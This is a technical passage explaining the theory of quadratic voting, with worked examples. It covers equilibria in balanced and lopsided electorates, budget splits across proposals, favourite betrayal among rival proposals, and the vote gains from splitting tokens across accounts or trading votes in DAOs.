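50P(v) − v² ≥ 50P(w) − w², and

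80P(w) − w² ≥ 80P(v) − v².

Adding the two lines cancels the costs and leaves 30(P(w) − P(v)) ≥ 0, so the voter with more at stake has at least as good a chance of winning. She can't have bought fewer votes, because the other voter would then be paying for extra votes that didn't improve her own chance of winning.

Votes rise strictly with the valuation. Differentiating the first-order condition gives the response rate from the previous section, P′/(2 − uP″). Its numerator is positive, and its denominator is nonnegative by the second-order condition.

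Nobody with a preference abstains. If a supporter with a given valuation bought no votes, supporters with less at stake wouldn't buy any either. There would then be some chance that all the other voters were such supporters and nobody else voted. Buying a small number of votes, h, would therefore raise her chance of winning by an amount proportional to h but cost only h², so the gain would exceed the cost if h were small enough. This argument assumes that voting takes no effort and that votes are divisible.

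### An evenly balanced electorate

The equilibrium depends on whether the average valuation is zero, counting opponents' valuations as negative. If it is zero, neither side has more at stake in expectation. Lalley and Weyl prove that in this case, when the number of voters N is large, each voter buys votes almost exactly in proportion to her valuation, and the number she buys shrinks like N to the power −1/4.

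The exponent comes from a short calculation. Let σ be the standard deviation of the valuations. If everyone buys pu/2 votes, the standard deviation of the total is (p/2)σ√N, because independent votes partly cancel out. The total follows a bell curve centred on zero, whose height at a tie is about 0.4 divided by that standard deviation. This height is also the amount by which one more vote raises a voter's chance of winning, so it must equal p:

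p = 0.4/((p/2)σ√N), or p² = 0.8/(σ√N).

Because p² falls like N to the power −1/2, p falls like N to the power −1/4. One square root comes from votes cancelling out, and the other from p being on both sides of the equation. If everyone bought more votes than this, the vote total would be more spread out, a tie would be less likely, and people would want to buy fewer.

With 10,000 voters and σ = 100, p is about 0.0089. A voter with 100 credits at stake buys 0.45 votes for 0.2 credits. The margin has a standard deviation of about 45 votes. With 16 times as many voters, she buys half as many votes, but the standard deviation of the margin doubles.

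Nobody in a balanced electorate tries to overturn the result alone, because no voter's valuation is high enough. A voter's net gain can have two peaks only if her valuation exceeds 8.27 times the variance of the margin, or about 16,500 credits here. That threshold rises with the square root of N, while the largest valuation stays the same.

### Why a lopsided electorate needs extremists

Exact balance is a special case. Suppose a million voters have valuations ranging from −100 to 100, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 50. If they all buy votes in proportion to their valuations, the supporters' expected lead is 5√N/50, or 100, standard deviations. Changing p doesn't affect this result, because it scales the lead and the standard deviation equally. The chance of an accidental tie is practically zero, so it can't give anyone a reason to buy votes.

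Yet voters can't all buy almost no votes. If supporters led by only one vote, any of the many opponents with more than a few credits at stake could overturn the lead. The lead can't be very large either. The most committed opponents have 100 credits at stake, so none of them would spend enough to overcome a lead of more than about ten votes. If the lead were safely above ten, nobody would challenge it, and supporters would save credits by buying fewer votes.

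The lead therefore settles at about ten votes, just low enough for an extremist to find it worth overturning. Lalley and Weyl prove that an extremist exists with probability of order 1/N, and that every other voter buys on the order of 1/N votes, again almost in proportion to her valuation. Supporters buy votes in case an extremist appears, and this keeps extremists rare because few voters care enough to overturn the resulting lead.

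This rough calculation assumes that the zone around a tie is narrow compared with ten votes. The valuations add up to about 5 million credits, so for the votes to total ten, a voter with u credits at stake must buy u/500,000 votes. Someone with 50 credits at stake buys 0.0001 votes. Since this equals pu/2, p must be about 0.000004.

An extremist buys votes until 100P′ = 2 × 10, the point where her chance of changing the result rises at a rate of 0.2 per extra vote. A supporter's extra vote has the same effect, but only if there is an extremist. If q is the chance that there is one, then p = 0.2q, and q is 0.00002, or one in 50,000. In general, q is roughly the largest stake on the losing side divided by the net gain to the whole electorate.

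When an extremist wins, the electorate misses out on a net gain of 5 million credits. The chance of this is one in 50,000, so the expected loss is about 100 credits, roughly what the extremist has at stake. Doubling the number of voters doubles the possible loss and halves its probability, so the expected loss stays at about 100 credits while the electorate's total stake grows.

The equilibrium requires voters to act on minute differences in their valuations. Suppose 4,000 people in a population of one million (0.4%) would be expected to have valuations within one credit of the most extreme possible. For the chance of an extremist to be one in 50,000, only opponents within about five billionths of a credit of that limit can be extremists. Someone with a millionth of a credit less at stake has to buy a tiny fraction of a vote, in proportion to her valuation. Kaplow and Kominers (2016), in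 *Who Will Vote Quadratically*, doubt that real voters would follow such a finely tuned strategy.

That objection is a strong criticism of the equilibrium's details, but a weaker one of the conclusion that the side with more at stake usually wins. That conclusion requires only that votes on both sides be roughly proportional to valuations. But if people with strong feelings tried to overturn results far more often than the equilibrium allows, everyone else's proportional votes, which add up to only ten, would not be enough to stop them.

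### What is proved and what is estimated

The firmest result is that, under these assumptions, the expected loss as a share of what is at stake falls to zero in every symmetric equilibrium as the electorate grows. The assumption of a common, fixed p is approximately right for almost all voters and fails only for those with valuations near the extremes.

Lalley and Weyl say that the loss "generically" falls at a rate of 1/N, and they compare this with the rate at which markets for private goods approach efficiency as competition grows. In a lopsided electorate, this rate matches the probability of an extremist. The loss as a share of the amount at stake can fall more slowly when the electorate is balanced. Suppose the zone around a tie runs from one vote behind to one vote ahead, and a side's chance of winning rises evenly across it. The average loss from close results is then a third of a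 credit, whatever the size of the electorate. The amount at stake grows only in proportion to √N, so the share falls like 1/√N. In the example with 10,000 voters, it is still only about one part in 24,000.

The rates also depend on a limit to what anyone can have at stake. Weyl uses approximations to study valuations with no such limit. If the number of people with at least u at stake falls with the cube of u, the chance of an extremist falls like 1/√N. For a million voters, that is on the order of one in a thousand, compared with one in a million in the bounded model. Both figures omit constant multipliers, which can matter a great deal. They were 20 in the example with a million voters.

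Results for the limit of a very large electorate are of little use for predicting how a committee will vote. If valuations average 5 with a standard deviation of 50, the expected total valuation in a group of a hundred is only one standard deviation above zero, so the group is neither balanced nor clearly lopsided. The evidence for small groups is numerical. Lalley and Weyl report that Bharat Chandar and Weyl computed equilibria for a range of distributions and found that quadratic voting rarely lost more than a few percent of the best possible outcome, while the loss under one person, one vote could approach 100%. These findings are limited to the distributions they tried and assume that voters play the equilibrium.

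#### When nobody knows which side is ahead

Voters in Lalley and Weyl's model know the distribution of valuations, so in a large lopsided electorate they know almost for certain which side should win. Weyl drops this assumption in his study of robustness, but he can't fully prove his results and assumes that some features of the basic model carry over.

In one of his examples, nobody knows what share of the population supports a proposal, and every share from 0 to 100% seems equally likely beforehand. Supporters care four times as much as opponents, so the proposal should pass if more than 20% of people support it. Each voter treats her own view as evidence about other people's, so supporters and opponents disagree about the chance of a tie.

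Let s be the share of voters in favor at which the votes would tie. A supporter's estimate of the chance that the true share is close to s is proportional to s, while an opponent's is proportional to 1 − s. The ratio of votes for to votes against is then 4s² to (1 − s)². The two sides are equal when 2s = 1 − s, or s = 1/3. Quadratic voting therefore wrongly rejects the proposal whenever support is between 20% and 33%. On average, this loses 2.6% of what is at stake. Majority rule, which needs 50% support, loses 13%.

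The error favours the expected loser, and it can be large when support is far from what voters expected. If voters expect 90% support and both sides care equally, a proposal needs 75% support to tie, so one with 74% fails, although majority rule would correctly pass it. The average loss is still small because support rarely falls that far below expectations. Across more than a hundred versions of this example, Weyl finds that quadratic voting never loses more than 5%. Majority rule sometimes does better, mostly when the two sides care about equally, but it can do far worse when a minority cares much more.

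### Several proposals and known valuations

Dimitri studies a different equilibrium, in which users with fixed budgets divide their votes among several proposals. All users have the same budget and valuations, and they all know this. A user's chance of winning on each proposal equals her share of the votes cast on it.

If each of C users casts v votes on a proposal, one more vote raises a user's chance by (C − 1)/(C²v). The first-order condition for a fixed budget is then

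u(C − 1)/(C²v) = 2λv.

Multiplying both sides by v shows that v² is proportional to u. Each user spends v² credits to cast v votes, so she divides her credits, not her votes, in proportion to her valuations. With budget B, she casts √(Bu/U) votes on a proposal she values at u, where U is the sum of her valuations.

The resident with 100 credits and valuations of 8, 4 and 1 would split them like this:

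| Proposal | Valuation | Votes, fixed p | Credits | Votes, equilibrium | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 8 | 8.89 | 79.0 | 7.84 | 61.5 |
| Library | 4 | 4.44 | 19.8 | 5.55 | 30.8 |
| Bus shelter | 1 | 1.11 | 1.2 | 2.77 | 7.7 |

The fixed-p split isn't an equilibrium here because p differs between proposals. Everybody cares most about the park and puts many votes on it, so an extra vote there changes a user's share by less. In equilibrium, a vote for the shelter adds 2.83 times as much probability as a vote for the park, since users cast 2.83 times as many votes on the park. So each user moves some of her credits away from the proposal that matters most to her.

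No user ends up better off than if they had all agreed on some other split, because when everyone casts the same votes, each has a 1/C chance on every proposal. With four users, the expected gain is 13/4, or 3.25, and it would be the same if they all divided their credits equally. But that agreement would not hold, because any one user could gain by moving votes to the park.

Dimitri shows that credits are proportional to valuations when the price of votes follows any power, not just the square. At a flat price of one credit per vote, each user casts 61.5, 30.8 and 7.7 votes, whereas with a fixed p she would put all 100 on the park. She spreads her votes even at a flat price because the share model has diminishing returns.

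Dimitri also considers a variant, alternative quadratic voting, in which the square of a voter's total votes must equal her budget. With 100 credits, she has ten votes to distribute. He concludes that her votes should be proportional to the square roots of her valuations, but his first-order condition contains a mistake. Moving a vote from one proposal to another leaves the total unchanged, so every vote costs the same wherever she casts it. The variant is therefore equivalent to a flat price with a budget of ten, and his formula for that case makes votes proportional to valuations, which gives 6.15, 3.08 and 0.77.

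#### Two users who want different things

With unequal users, Dimitri finds formulas for two users and two proposals but no simple solution. Suppose one user has 13 credits and values the proposals at 10 and 5. The other has 9 credits, values them at 5 and 10, and is on the opposite side of both. Solving the four first-order conditions numerically gives this equilibrium:

| | Votes on the first | Votes on the second | Chance on the first | Chance on the second |
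|---|---|---|---|---|
| User with 13 credits | 2.91 | 2.13 | 63% | 46% |
| User with 9 credits | 1.69 | 2.48 | 37% | 54% |

The two proposals attract the same total number of votes, about 4.6. Dimitri shows that the ratio between the totals depends only on the valuations, not the budgets. Each proposal has a product, which is one user's valuation of it times the other's, and the ratio of the total votes is the fourth root of the ratio between these products. Here both products are 50, so the totals are equal. If one user cared equally about both proposals and the other cared 16 times as much about the first, the first would attract twice as many votes.

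One user's priorities therefore affect how the other splits votes. If a rival cares almost only about the first proposal, she puts very few votes on the second. The other user then needs only a few votes to have a good chance of winning the second, so it makes sense to spend the remaining credits opposing her on the first. As her valuations become more lopsided, both users end up putting nearly all their credits on the proposal she cares about.

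This is a more tactical kind of voting than Lalley and Weyl's, and it suits a committee of people who know each other well. It also keeps the share model's odd feature that the side with fewer votes still has a substantial chance of winning. Under ordinary majority rule, the same two users have no stable pair of splits. The stronger user can match the weaker user's votes on both proposals with 9 credits and has enough left over to win both. But any split the stronger user chooses leaves one proposal with no more than √6.5, or 2.55, votes, and the weaker user can win that one with three. At least one of them would therefore want to change her split after seeing the other's, so each has to choose unpredictably.

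### Who votes last

When splits are unstable, it matters what each voter can see before voting. In Dimitri's example, if the stronger user puts three votes on the first proposal and two on the second, she wins only the first, because her rival puts three votes on the second. But if she knows that her rival has put nothing on the first, she needs only one vote there. This leaves 12 credits for the second proposal, enough for 3.46 votes, and she wins both.

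The weaker user can also benefit from moving last, though by less. If she sees that the stronger user has split her votes three and two, she can win the second proposal for just over 4 credits. If the stronger user instead defends the second proposal with three votes, she has only two votes left for the first, and the weaker user wins that one. When the stronger user moves first, she does best to give up the second proposal and gain 10, compared with the 15 she gains by moving last, which leaves the weaker user with nothing.

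Dimitri also asks what happens if users choose their votes round by round, after seeing earlier results. For identical users in the share model, this changes nothing. After voting on the park, the resident has 38.5 credits left for the library and the shelter. Dividing them 4 to 1 gives 30.8 and 7.7, as she planned. Dimitri calls such a user dynamically consistent.

The result holds in more cases than he checked. If one user overspends on the park, the others don't need to revise their plans, because dividing credits in proportion to valuations remains an equilibrium when budgets differ. No user can gain by spending more early to influence how the others divide their remaining credits. These results hold only if everyone values the proposals in the same proportions, which is unlikely in practice.

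Kovalchuk and colleagues conclude that organisers must keep votes secret until everyone has voted. Otherwise the last voter can see how many votes each side has on every proposal and split her votes accordingly. They recommend combining quadratic voting with cryptographic methods that hide the ballots, since votes recorded openly on a blockchain are visible as soon as they arrive.

Knowing how others have voted helps a voter little under the share model, but it can help her much more under majority rule. Suppose she has 100 credits and two proposals are worth 50 credits each to her. The others have cast one vote on her side and ten against on the first proposal, and three on her side and seven against on the second. If she doesn't know these totals, an even split of 7.07 votes each is reasonable. Under the share model, the best split with full knowledge is 7.53 and 6.58, which raises her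 expected gain by less than a tenth of a credit. Under majority rule, the even split wins only the second proposal, where she is four votes behind. If she knows the totals, she can win both by buying just over nine votes on the first and just over four on the second, for a little more than 97 credits. Secrecy therefore benefits her opponents by denying her the 50 credits she would gain from the first proposal.

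The problem also occurs in large electorates. In the balanced electorate of 10,000, a voter with 100 credits at stake buys 0.45 votes and expects a net gain of 0.2 credits. If she could vote last and see the running total, she would overturn the result whenever her side was less than ten votes behind. That would happen about 9% of the time, and her expected net gain would be nearly 6 credits, about thirty times as much. Her valuation is not unusual in that electorate, so many others would have the same reason to wait until the last moment.

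## When only one of the proposals can win

In every ballot so far, each proposal has passed or failed on its own. That changes if a town wants a park, a library and a car park but its one vacant plot has room for only one of them. A vote for the park then lowers the chances of the other two, so a voter can no longer score each proposal separately and add up the scores.

Let uⱼ be what proposal j is worth to her if it wins. Only the differences between these numbers matter, because exactly one proposal wins. Votes can be negative, and a vote against a proposal costs as much as a vote for it. A voter who pays in money maximises

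u₁P₁ + u₂P₂ + … − (v₁² + v₂² + …),

where each chance of winning, P, now depends on all of her votes.

One more vote for the park takes some probability from the library and some from the car park. Let qⱼₖ, the pairwise pivotality, be the probability that one more vote for j takes from k. It is high if j and k are likely to be nearly tied for first place. Each unit of probability that moves from k to j gains her uⱼ − uₖ, so the first-order condition is

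2vⱼ = qⱼ₁(uⱼ − u₁) + qⱼ₂(uⱼ − u₂) + …

Suppose a resident values the park at 1,000 credits, the library at 600 and the car park at 0, and each pairwise pivotality is either 1 percentage point or zero.

| Proposals in contention | Park (10) | Library (6) | Car park (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and library | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Park and car park | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Library and car park | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| All three equally | 7 | 1 | −8 |

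The last row is the sum of the other three. Each pair of proposals adds some votes for the one she prefers and the same number against the other, so her votes always sum to zero. If there are m proposals and every pair has the same pivotality q, the condition simplifies to

vⱼ = (mq/2)(uⱼ − ū),

where ū is the average of her valuations. Here the average is 5.33, so her votes are in the ratio 4.67 to 0.67 to −5.33, or 7 to 1 to −8. She spends more on opposing the car park than on supporting the park. If she treated the proposals as separate questions and voted in the ratio 10 to 6 to 0, the same spending would bring her only 61% of the gain.

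Monroe and Waggoner (2024) prove in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* that each voter's votes sum to zero in equilibrium. Adding the same number to all of a voter's votes doesn't change any proposal's lead over another, so she should choose the cheapest of the ballots with the same effect, which is the one whose votes sum to zero.

An example from Georgescu and colleagues has three voters and three proposals. None of the ballots sums to zero, so every voter overpays.

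| | Voter A | Voter B | Voter C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 6 | −4 | 1 | 3 |
| Second proposal | −3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Third proposal | 1 | −10 | 7 | −2 |
| Cost | 46 | 141 | 51 | 238 |
| Refund | 96 | 48.5 | 93.5 | 238 |
| Cheapest ballot with the same effect | 41 | 114 | 24 | 179 |

The first two proposals tie, and each wins with probability one half. Voter C could have cast −2, −2 and 4 votes for 24 credits instead of 51, and voter B could have cast −1, 8 and −7 for 114 instead of 141. Neither change would affect the tie.

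### When the favourite is out of the running

If only the library and the car park can win, the resident casts no votes for the park, her favourite, and votes for the library instead. Even if the park has a chance, she casts more votes for the library than for the park when a near-tie between the library and the car park is more than three times as likely as a near-tie involving the park. She never votes against the park, though, because every term in the first-order condition for her votes on it is positive or zero.

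Voting theorists call it favourite betrayal when a voter gains by rating another proposal above the one she likes best. Georgescu and colleagues prove that quadratic voting does not prevent it, with or without a fixed budget. In their example, three proposals are worth 0, 900 and 910 to a voter, and the only other voter has given them 10, 7 and −100 votes. Making the third proposal, her favourite, win would take more than 6,000 credits. If she instead spends 16 credits on four votes for the second proposal, it wins by 11 to 10 and she gains 900.

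She can do this with half the credits. Casting two votes for the second proposal and two against the first uses 8 credits, and the second proposal wins 9 to 8. Her favourite still ranks below her second choice on this ballot, so the conclusion still holds. The example assumes that she knows the other ballot, but by the first-order condition she only needs a guess about which proposals are in contention.

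Plurality voting, in which each person votes for one proposal and the one with the most votes wins, has the same weakness. In the comparison by Georgescu and colleagues, approval voting and score voting avoid it. Under those rules, a voter can give her favourite the top mark without reducing the support she can give her second choice.

Georgescu and colleagues also prove that quadratic voting is independent of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that a new proposal cannot change which of two existing ones ranks higher. Their proof assumes that voters keep the same votes on the existing proposals when a new one appears. However, a voter who follows the first-order condition changes them. The resident casts two votes against the library when only the park and the library are on the ballot, but casts one vote for the library once the car park joins as an equal contender.

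### No negative votes, or not enough credits

If organisers bar negative votes, a voter who pays in money changes any negative number on her ballot to zero and leaves the rest alone. The resident then casts 7, 1 and 0, and her votes no longer sum to zero. She could keep the full effect of her original ballot by adding eight to each number on it, giving 15, 9 and 0, but this would cost 306 credits instead of 114, and the extra votes are not worth that much to her.

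A budget changes the scale of her ballot. If she has only 100 credits, too few to cast 7, 1 and −8, she reduces every number by 6%, to 6.56, 0.94 and −7.49. The votes still sum to zero. If her credits expire after the election, she spends all 100 even when only the library and the car park are in contention, casting about 7.07 votes for the library and 7.07 against the car park instead of three for and three against. When credits expire, only the ratios between the pivotalities matter, as with separate proposals.

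Barring negative votes harms the result more than it harms any one voter's ballot. Suppose 300 people choose between three proposals. Half value the proposals at 3, 2 and 0 credits, and the other half at 0, 2 and 3. The second proposal is nobody's favourite, but it has the highest total value, at 600 credits against 450 for each of the others. If voters can't cast negative votes and everyone expects a close race between the first and third proposals, each person casts 0.375 votes for their favourite. The first and third proposals then get about 56 votes each, as close as everyone expected, and the second gets almost none.

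With negative votes, each person would also cast 0.375 votes against the proposal she likes least. The votes for and against each favourite would then cancel out, leaving all three proposals level at zero, so the expectation that only two could win would no longer hold. Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers*, give this as the main reason for allowing votes against a proposal. Without them, any two proposals can become the only serious contenders just because people expect it.

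### The best proposal in a large electorate

Eguia and colleagues analyse a rule in which voters can buy fractions of a vote, v votes cost cv² for some fixed c, and each voter's payment goes to the others in equal shares. A lottery picks the winner, with each proposal's chance proportional to e (about 2.72) raised to the power of its vote total. A proposal one vote ahead of another is therefore about 2.72 times as likely to win, and one ten votes ahead is about 22,000 times as likely.

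Under this lottery, the pairwise pivotality of two proposals is the product of their chances of winning, or the expected product if the voter is unsure of the totals. If she knows the totals, the first-order condition becomes

2cvⱼ = Pⱼ(uⱼ − E),

where E is what she expects to gain from the lottery as a whole. Suppose the park, the library and the car park have chances of 10%, 50% and 40%. The lottery is then worth 4 to the resident, and her votes are in the ratio 3 to 5 to −8. Favourite betrayal therefore occurs under this rule too.

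The theorem of Eguia and colleagues covers any number of proposals. Each voter has a list of valuations between 0 and 1, drawn independently of other voters' lists from a distribution known to the voters but not necessarily to the organiser. No two proposals can have the same average valuation, and for each proposal there must be some chance that a voter cares about almost nothing else. Under these assumptions, in every symmetric Bayes-Nash equilibrium, the probability that the proposal with the highest total value wins approaches 1 as the electorate grows, and each person's payment approaches zero. Earlier versions of the paper assumed that voters know one another's valuations, and Eguia and colleagues report the same result for that case.

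With three proposals and a large electorate, each person's votes become tiny, and all voters face nearly the same pairwise pivotalities. A proposal's total vote then depends on how its average valuation compares with those of its rivals. The best proposal has the highest average valuation, so its total is positive, and the worst has the lowest, so its total is negative. The gap between them grows until the worst has almost no chance of winning. The middle proposal's only serious rival is then the best one, which voters prefer on balance, so the middle proposal cannot stay ahead either.

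In the same paper's example of 300 voters with a compromise, the compromise wins with a probability of more than 96%. It would have no chance under plurality rule if everyone voted sincerely for a favourite. The first-order condition explains the difference, because each pair of opposed voters adds twice as many votes to the compromise as they take, on balance, from either of the other proposals. With c = 1, the totals settle with the compromise about four votes ahead of each of its two rivals, which gives it a 96% chance of winning. By the same calculation, 300,000 voters would produce a lead of only about ten votes, but the chance of a wrong result would fall to roughly 1 in 11,000.

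The lottery also removes the extremists of Lalley and Weyl's model. A trailing proposal always has some chance of winning, so people keep buying votes, and the lead eventually grows larger than any individual would pay to reverse. But a proposal with fewer votes sometimes wins, and among the 300 voters this would happen about once in 27 times.

Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues add in *A New Consensus Protocol* that the vote totals rank all the proposals from most to least valued, but do not show how much the proposals differ in value. A losing proposal attracts opposition in proportion to its shortfall in value times its remaining chance of winning, so people stop opposing it once it has almost no chance. If the best proposal is worth 0.6 on average and two others are worth 0.5 and 0.2, a rough calculation puts the last two only about 1.4 votes apart, however large the electorate.

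Mistaken beliefs do not always spoil the result. Eguia and colleagues calculate that the compromise would still win more than 57% of the time if all 300 voters wrongly believed that almost everyone shared the first group's preferences. The result can fail if people who prefer a worse proposal overestimate how much their votes matter. It also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. Eguia and colleagues therefore consider it more relevant to large groups of firms or shareholders than to citizens, and do not propose the rule for democratic elections.

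Monroe and Waggoner prove guarantees for groups of a particular size. These need no assumption about where valuations come from, but voters must know one another's valuations. If c is at least half the largest valuation, each voter's expected net gain is concave in her votes, so the first-order condition finds her best ballot. With two proposals and a suitable c, the expected value of the result is then at least 1 − (2/T)^(2/5) of the best possible, where T is the total value of the better proposal divided by the largest single valuation. If T is 500, the expected value is at least 89% of the best possible.

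For m proposals, the known guarantee is only 1/m, or a third when there are three. Picking the winner at random would guarantee as much, since the best proposal would win one time in m and valuations in the model are never negative. It is an open question whether the lottery rule has a better guarantee for small groups with three or more proposals.

### Do these results carry over to fixed budgets?

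Georgescu and colleagues give what they describe as the first formal definition of quadratic voting with a fixed budget and several rival proposals. Each voter gets B credits for a single election. She casts a whole number of votes, positive or negative, on each proposal, and the squares of these numbers can add up to at most B. The proposal with the highest total wins, and ties are broken at random. A voter's utility is the value she expects from the winning proposal, with nothing subtracted for the credits she uses.

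They argue that results for the version with money also hold for this one in large electorates. Each person's payment shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, so in a large enough electorate even a very small budget would cover what everyone wants to spend. But payments shrink only because an unspent dollar keeps its value. A voter whose credits expire spends them all, however small her chance of affecting the result.

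Suppose 600,000 people prefer the first of two proposals by $1 each and 400,000 prefer the second by $10 each. The second is better by $3.4 million in total, and under the lottery rule with money it would almost certainly win. With 100 expiring credits each, everyone can cast seven votes for her preferred proposal and seven against the other, however strongly she feels. The first proposal then wins by 2.8 million votes. A larger electorate with the same proportions would widen the margin, so the efficiency result does not carry over to expiring credits.

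The argument does work if voters can save credits for later decisions and the saved credits keep their value. A cap on spending then has no effect if everyone wants to spend less than the cap. Even so, the theorem of Eguia and colleagues covers divisible votes and a lottery, whereas Georgescu and colleagues require whole votes and the proposal with the highest total wins. None of the 300 voters has a best ballot with more than about 0.02 votes for or against any proposal, and a rule that requires whole votes would not allow such a ballot.

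### Checking whether the ballots are stable

As the number of proposals grows, it soon becomes impractical to test whether a set of ballots is a Nash equilibrium by trying every alternative ballot for each voter. With 20 proposals and between −2 and 2 votes on each, a single voter could cast about 95 trillion different ballots. Georgescu and colleagues prove that a much faster test exists, with or without a budget. Its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

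When a voter has a fixed budget of B credits, the method tries each possible value of V, the highest total that any losing proposal may have. She cannot move a proposal by more than √B votes, so there are only about 2√B values to try. For each value, she can either bring a proposal's total to exactly V + 1, so that it is among the winners, or make sure its total is no higher than V. Each option takes a known number of credits.

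The method then takes the proposals one at a time. For every possible number of winners and every amount of credits spent so far, it records only the highest total value she could have secured, so it doesn't have to list whole ballots. The number of steps grows in proportion to B√B times the square of the number of proposals. For 20 proposals and 100 credits, it takes on the order of 400,000 steps per voter.

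In the favourite betrayal example, the proposals stand at 10, 7 and −100 before the voter casts her ballot. If V is 10, she has to raise the second proposal from 7 to 11 to make it win, which takes 16 credits. If V is 8, she raises it to 9 and lowers the first proposal to 8, using 4 credits on each change. The method also finds this second ballot, which takes half as many credits as the one Georgescu and colleagues use in the example.

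The test needs every voter's ballot and valuations, so organisers could not run it on a real election where valuations are private. It can confirm that a given set of ballots is an equilibrium, but it does not find one, and the proof does not show that an equilibrium always exists.

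## Several accounts and traded votes

The formula for the best split assumes that each person has one ballot and fills it in alone. Suppose instead that the resident with 100 credits, who values the park at 8, the library at 4 and the bus shelter at 1, opens a second account and moves half her credits into it. Each account can buy √50, or 7.07, votes on a single proposal. Together they can buy 14.14, compared with ten from one account. In general, B credits spread evenly over n accounts buy

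n × √(B/n) = √(nB)

votes, which is √n times as many as one account could buy. Four accounts double her votes and a hundred multiply them by ten. An even spread is best because an extra credit buys more votes in the account that holds less. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many.

Dimitri solves the case of two accounts when each vote adds a fixed p to the chance of success. The first-order condition for each account is still pu = 2λv, so the two accounts vote identically. Each casts

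vᵣ = uᵣ × √(B/(2(u₁² + u₂² + …)))

votes on proposal r, and together they cast √2 times as many as a single account. The resident's totals rise from 8.89, 4.44 and 1.11 to 12.57, 6.29 and 1.57. The ratio is still 8 to 4 to 1, so her votes still show her priorities correctly, but they now count for too much against her neighbours' votes.

If organisers allow only whole votes, splitting credits across accounts can also distort the priorities she expresses. With 100 accounts of one credit each, every vote uses one credit, however many she casts for the same proposal, so she should cast all 100 for the park.

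The gain from extra accounts also depends on how people pay. If a voter pays with money, spreading V votes evenly over n accounts costs V²/n, so the first-order condition becomes pu = 2V/n and she buys n times as many votes as she would with one account. Organisers face the same problem if they give every new account its own allowance.

| Form of payment | Votes on one proposal, one account | Votes on one proposal, n accounts |
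|---|---|---|
| Money | pu/2 | n × pu/2 |
| A fixed stock of credits, divided among accounts | √B | √n × √B |
| A new allowance of B credits for each account | √B | n × √B |

### What fees and minimum balances can prevent

Opening a blockchain account is nearly free, but using it costs money. In *Concave is the New Linear*, Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) ask whether such costs make splitting tokens across accounts unprofitable. They study DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations), whose members vote with tokens they own. In their model, an attacker has a fixed stock of tokens and wants as many votes as possible. She may pay a one-off setup cost, and she pays fees to fund each account and vote with it. Each account may also need a minimum balance.

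Let c be the fees per account, in credits, and x the credits left for votes. The account uses x + c credits to cast √x votes, so it yields √x/(x + c) votes per credit. This is highest when x = c. Half her credits then go to fees, and each credit yields 1/(2√c) votes, however many credits she has. If c is 4, she gets about 25 votes from 100 credits and 2,500 from 10,000, compared with about 10 and 100 votes from a single account.

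Quadrupling the fee per account halves the votes a voter can get by splitting her credits, but her votes remain proportional to her wealth. A minimum balance of 25 credits would cut the 2,500 votes to about 1,720. Fees stop a voter from splitting only if her budget is less than three times the fee for one account, so they deter small holders but not large ones.

Part of the result covers every rule that bases votes on an account's balance alone. If some balance earns any votes, an attacker can open as many accounts with that balance as her tokens allow, so her votes grow at least in proportion to her tokens. For rules that are positive, increasing and concave, such as the square root, other powers between 0 and 1, and logarithms, Bennett and colleagues also find the exact rate at which her votes grow. A fee that rose with each additional account could stop the attack, but the organiser would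 have to know which accounts belong to the same person.

In one variant of quadratic voting, a voter with B credits casts √B votes on every proposal she supports, without dividing her credits among the proposals. She can still gain votes by splitting her credits across several accounts. With 100 credits in one account she casts ten votes on each proposal, and with 25 credits in each of four accounts she casts twenty. Kovalchuk and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they say that this variant is not vulnerable.

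Bennett and colleagues estimated the cost of an attack by recalculating the votes on 50 past proposals from five DAOs under several rules. At Uniswap, a currency exchange, an attacker would need tokens worth $303 million on average to match all the votes cast if each token carried one vote, but about $75,000 under quadratic voting with the tokens split across accounts. The same $75,000 in one account would buy only 1/259 of the votes needed. By their formula, an attacker would need roughly 134,000 accounts to get 259 times as many votes.

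The calculation assumes that everyone else keeps their tokens in the accounts they used at the time. If the other voters split theirs just as finely, votes would again be proportional to tokens and the attacker would need $303 million. Quadratic voting without identity checks therefore penalises people who don't split their tokens across accounts.

Weyl considers the same fraud in an election the size of California's. He estimates that one person posing as one or two dozen people could do real damage if nobody expected it. If voters knew about the fraud and bought more votes in response, the fraudster would need hundreds of thousands of identities, which he thinks the authorities could not miss. This argument works for a state with an electoral roll, but on a blockchain nobody checks whether 134,000 accounts belong to different people.

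The direct remedy is to give each person one credential, based for example on an eye scan or on who vouches for them. Bennett and colleagues point out that this works only if collecting enough credentials costs more than winning the vote is worth. They therefore suggest combining rules, such as requiring a proposal to pass both a quadratic vote and an ordinary token vote. An attacker would then need as many tokens to win the second vote as they would without quadratic voting, but so would everyone else, and large holders would regain a veto.

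### Trading votes

Voters can get the same advantage without false accounts by trading votes. Kovalchuk and colleagues imagine three voters with 3 credits each, who each care about a different proposal. If each voter spends all her credits on her own proposal, it gets √3 (about 1.73) votes. If they instead agree to cast one vote each on all three proposals, each still spends 3 credits, but every proposal gets 3 votes. This is √3 times as many, the same gain each voter would get by dividing her credits among three accounts.

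The agreement is fragile because all three voters are tempted to break it. If one voter puts everything on her own proposal, that proposal gets 3.73 votes, including the two from the other voters, while the other proposals get only 2 each. If all three do this, each proposal is back at 1.73 votes.

Sharing votes is cheaper because the price of a further vote depends on how many the same person has already bought. If k people cast v₁, v₂ and so on, and their average is m, their total cost is

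v₁² + v₂² + … = km² + (v₁ − m)² + (v₂ − m)² + …

For a fixed total of votes, a group spends the fewest credits when everyone casts the same number, because each member's difference from the average adds its square to the credits spent. Someone who casts ten votes alone spends 100 credits. If she and nine friends cast one vote each instead, they spend 10 in total.

Averaging alone lowers the group's bill without changing the result, but a group that can buy votes more cheaply will want more of them. If M members pay in money and their valuations add up to U, they maximise pUV − V²/M, where V is their total number of votes. The first-order condition gives V = MpU/2, which is M times what they would buy separately. Weyl's explanation is that a member who votes alone ignores the benefit her votes bring to the others. *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, a blog post, warns that this advantage grows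 with the size of the group, so results would depend heavily on who can organise.

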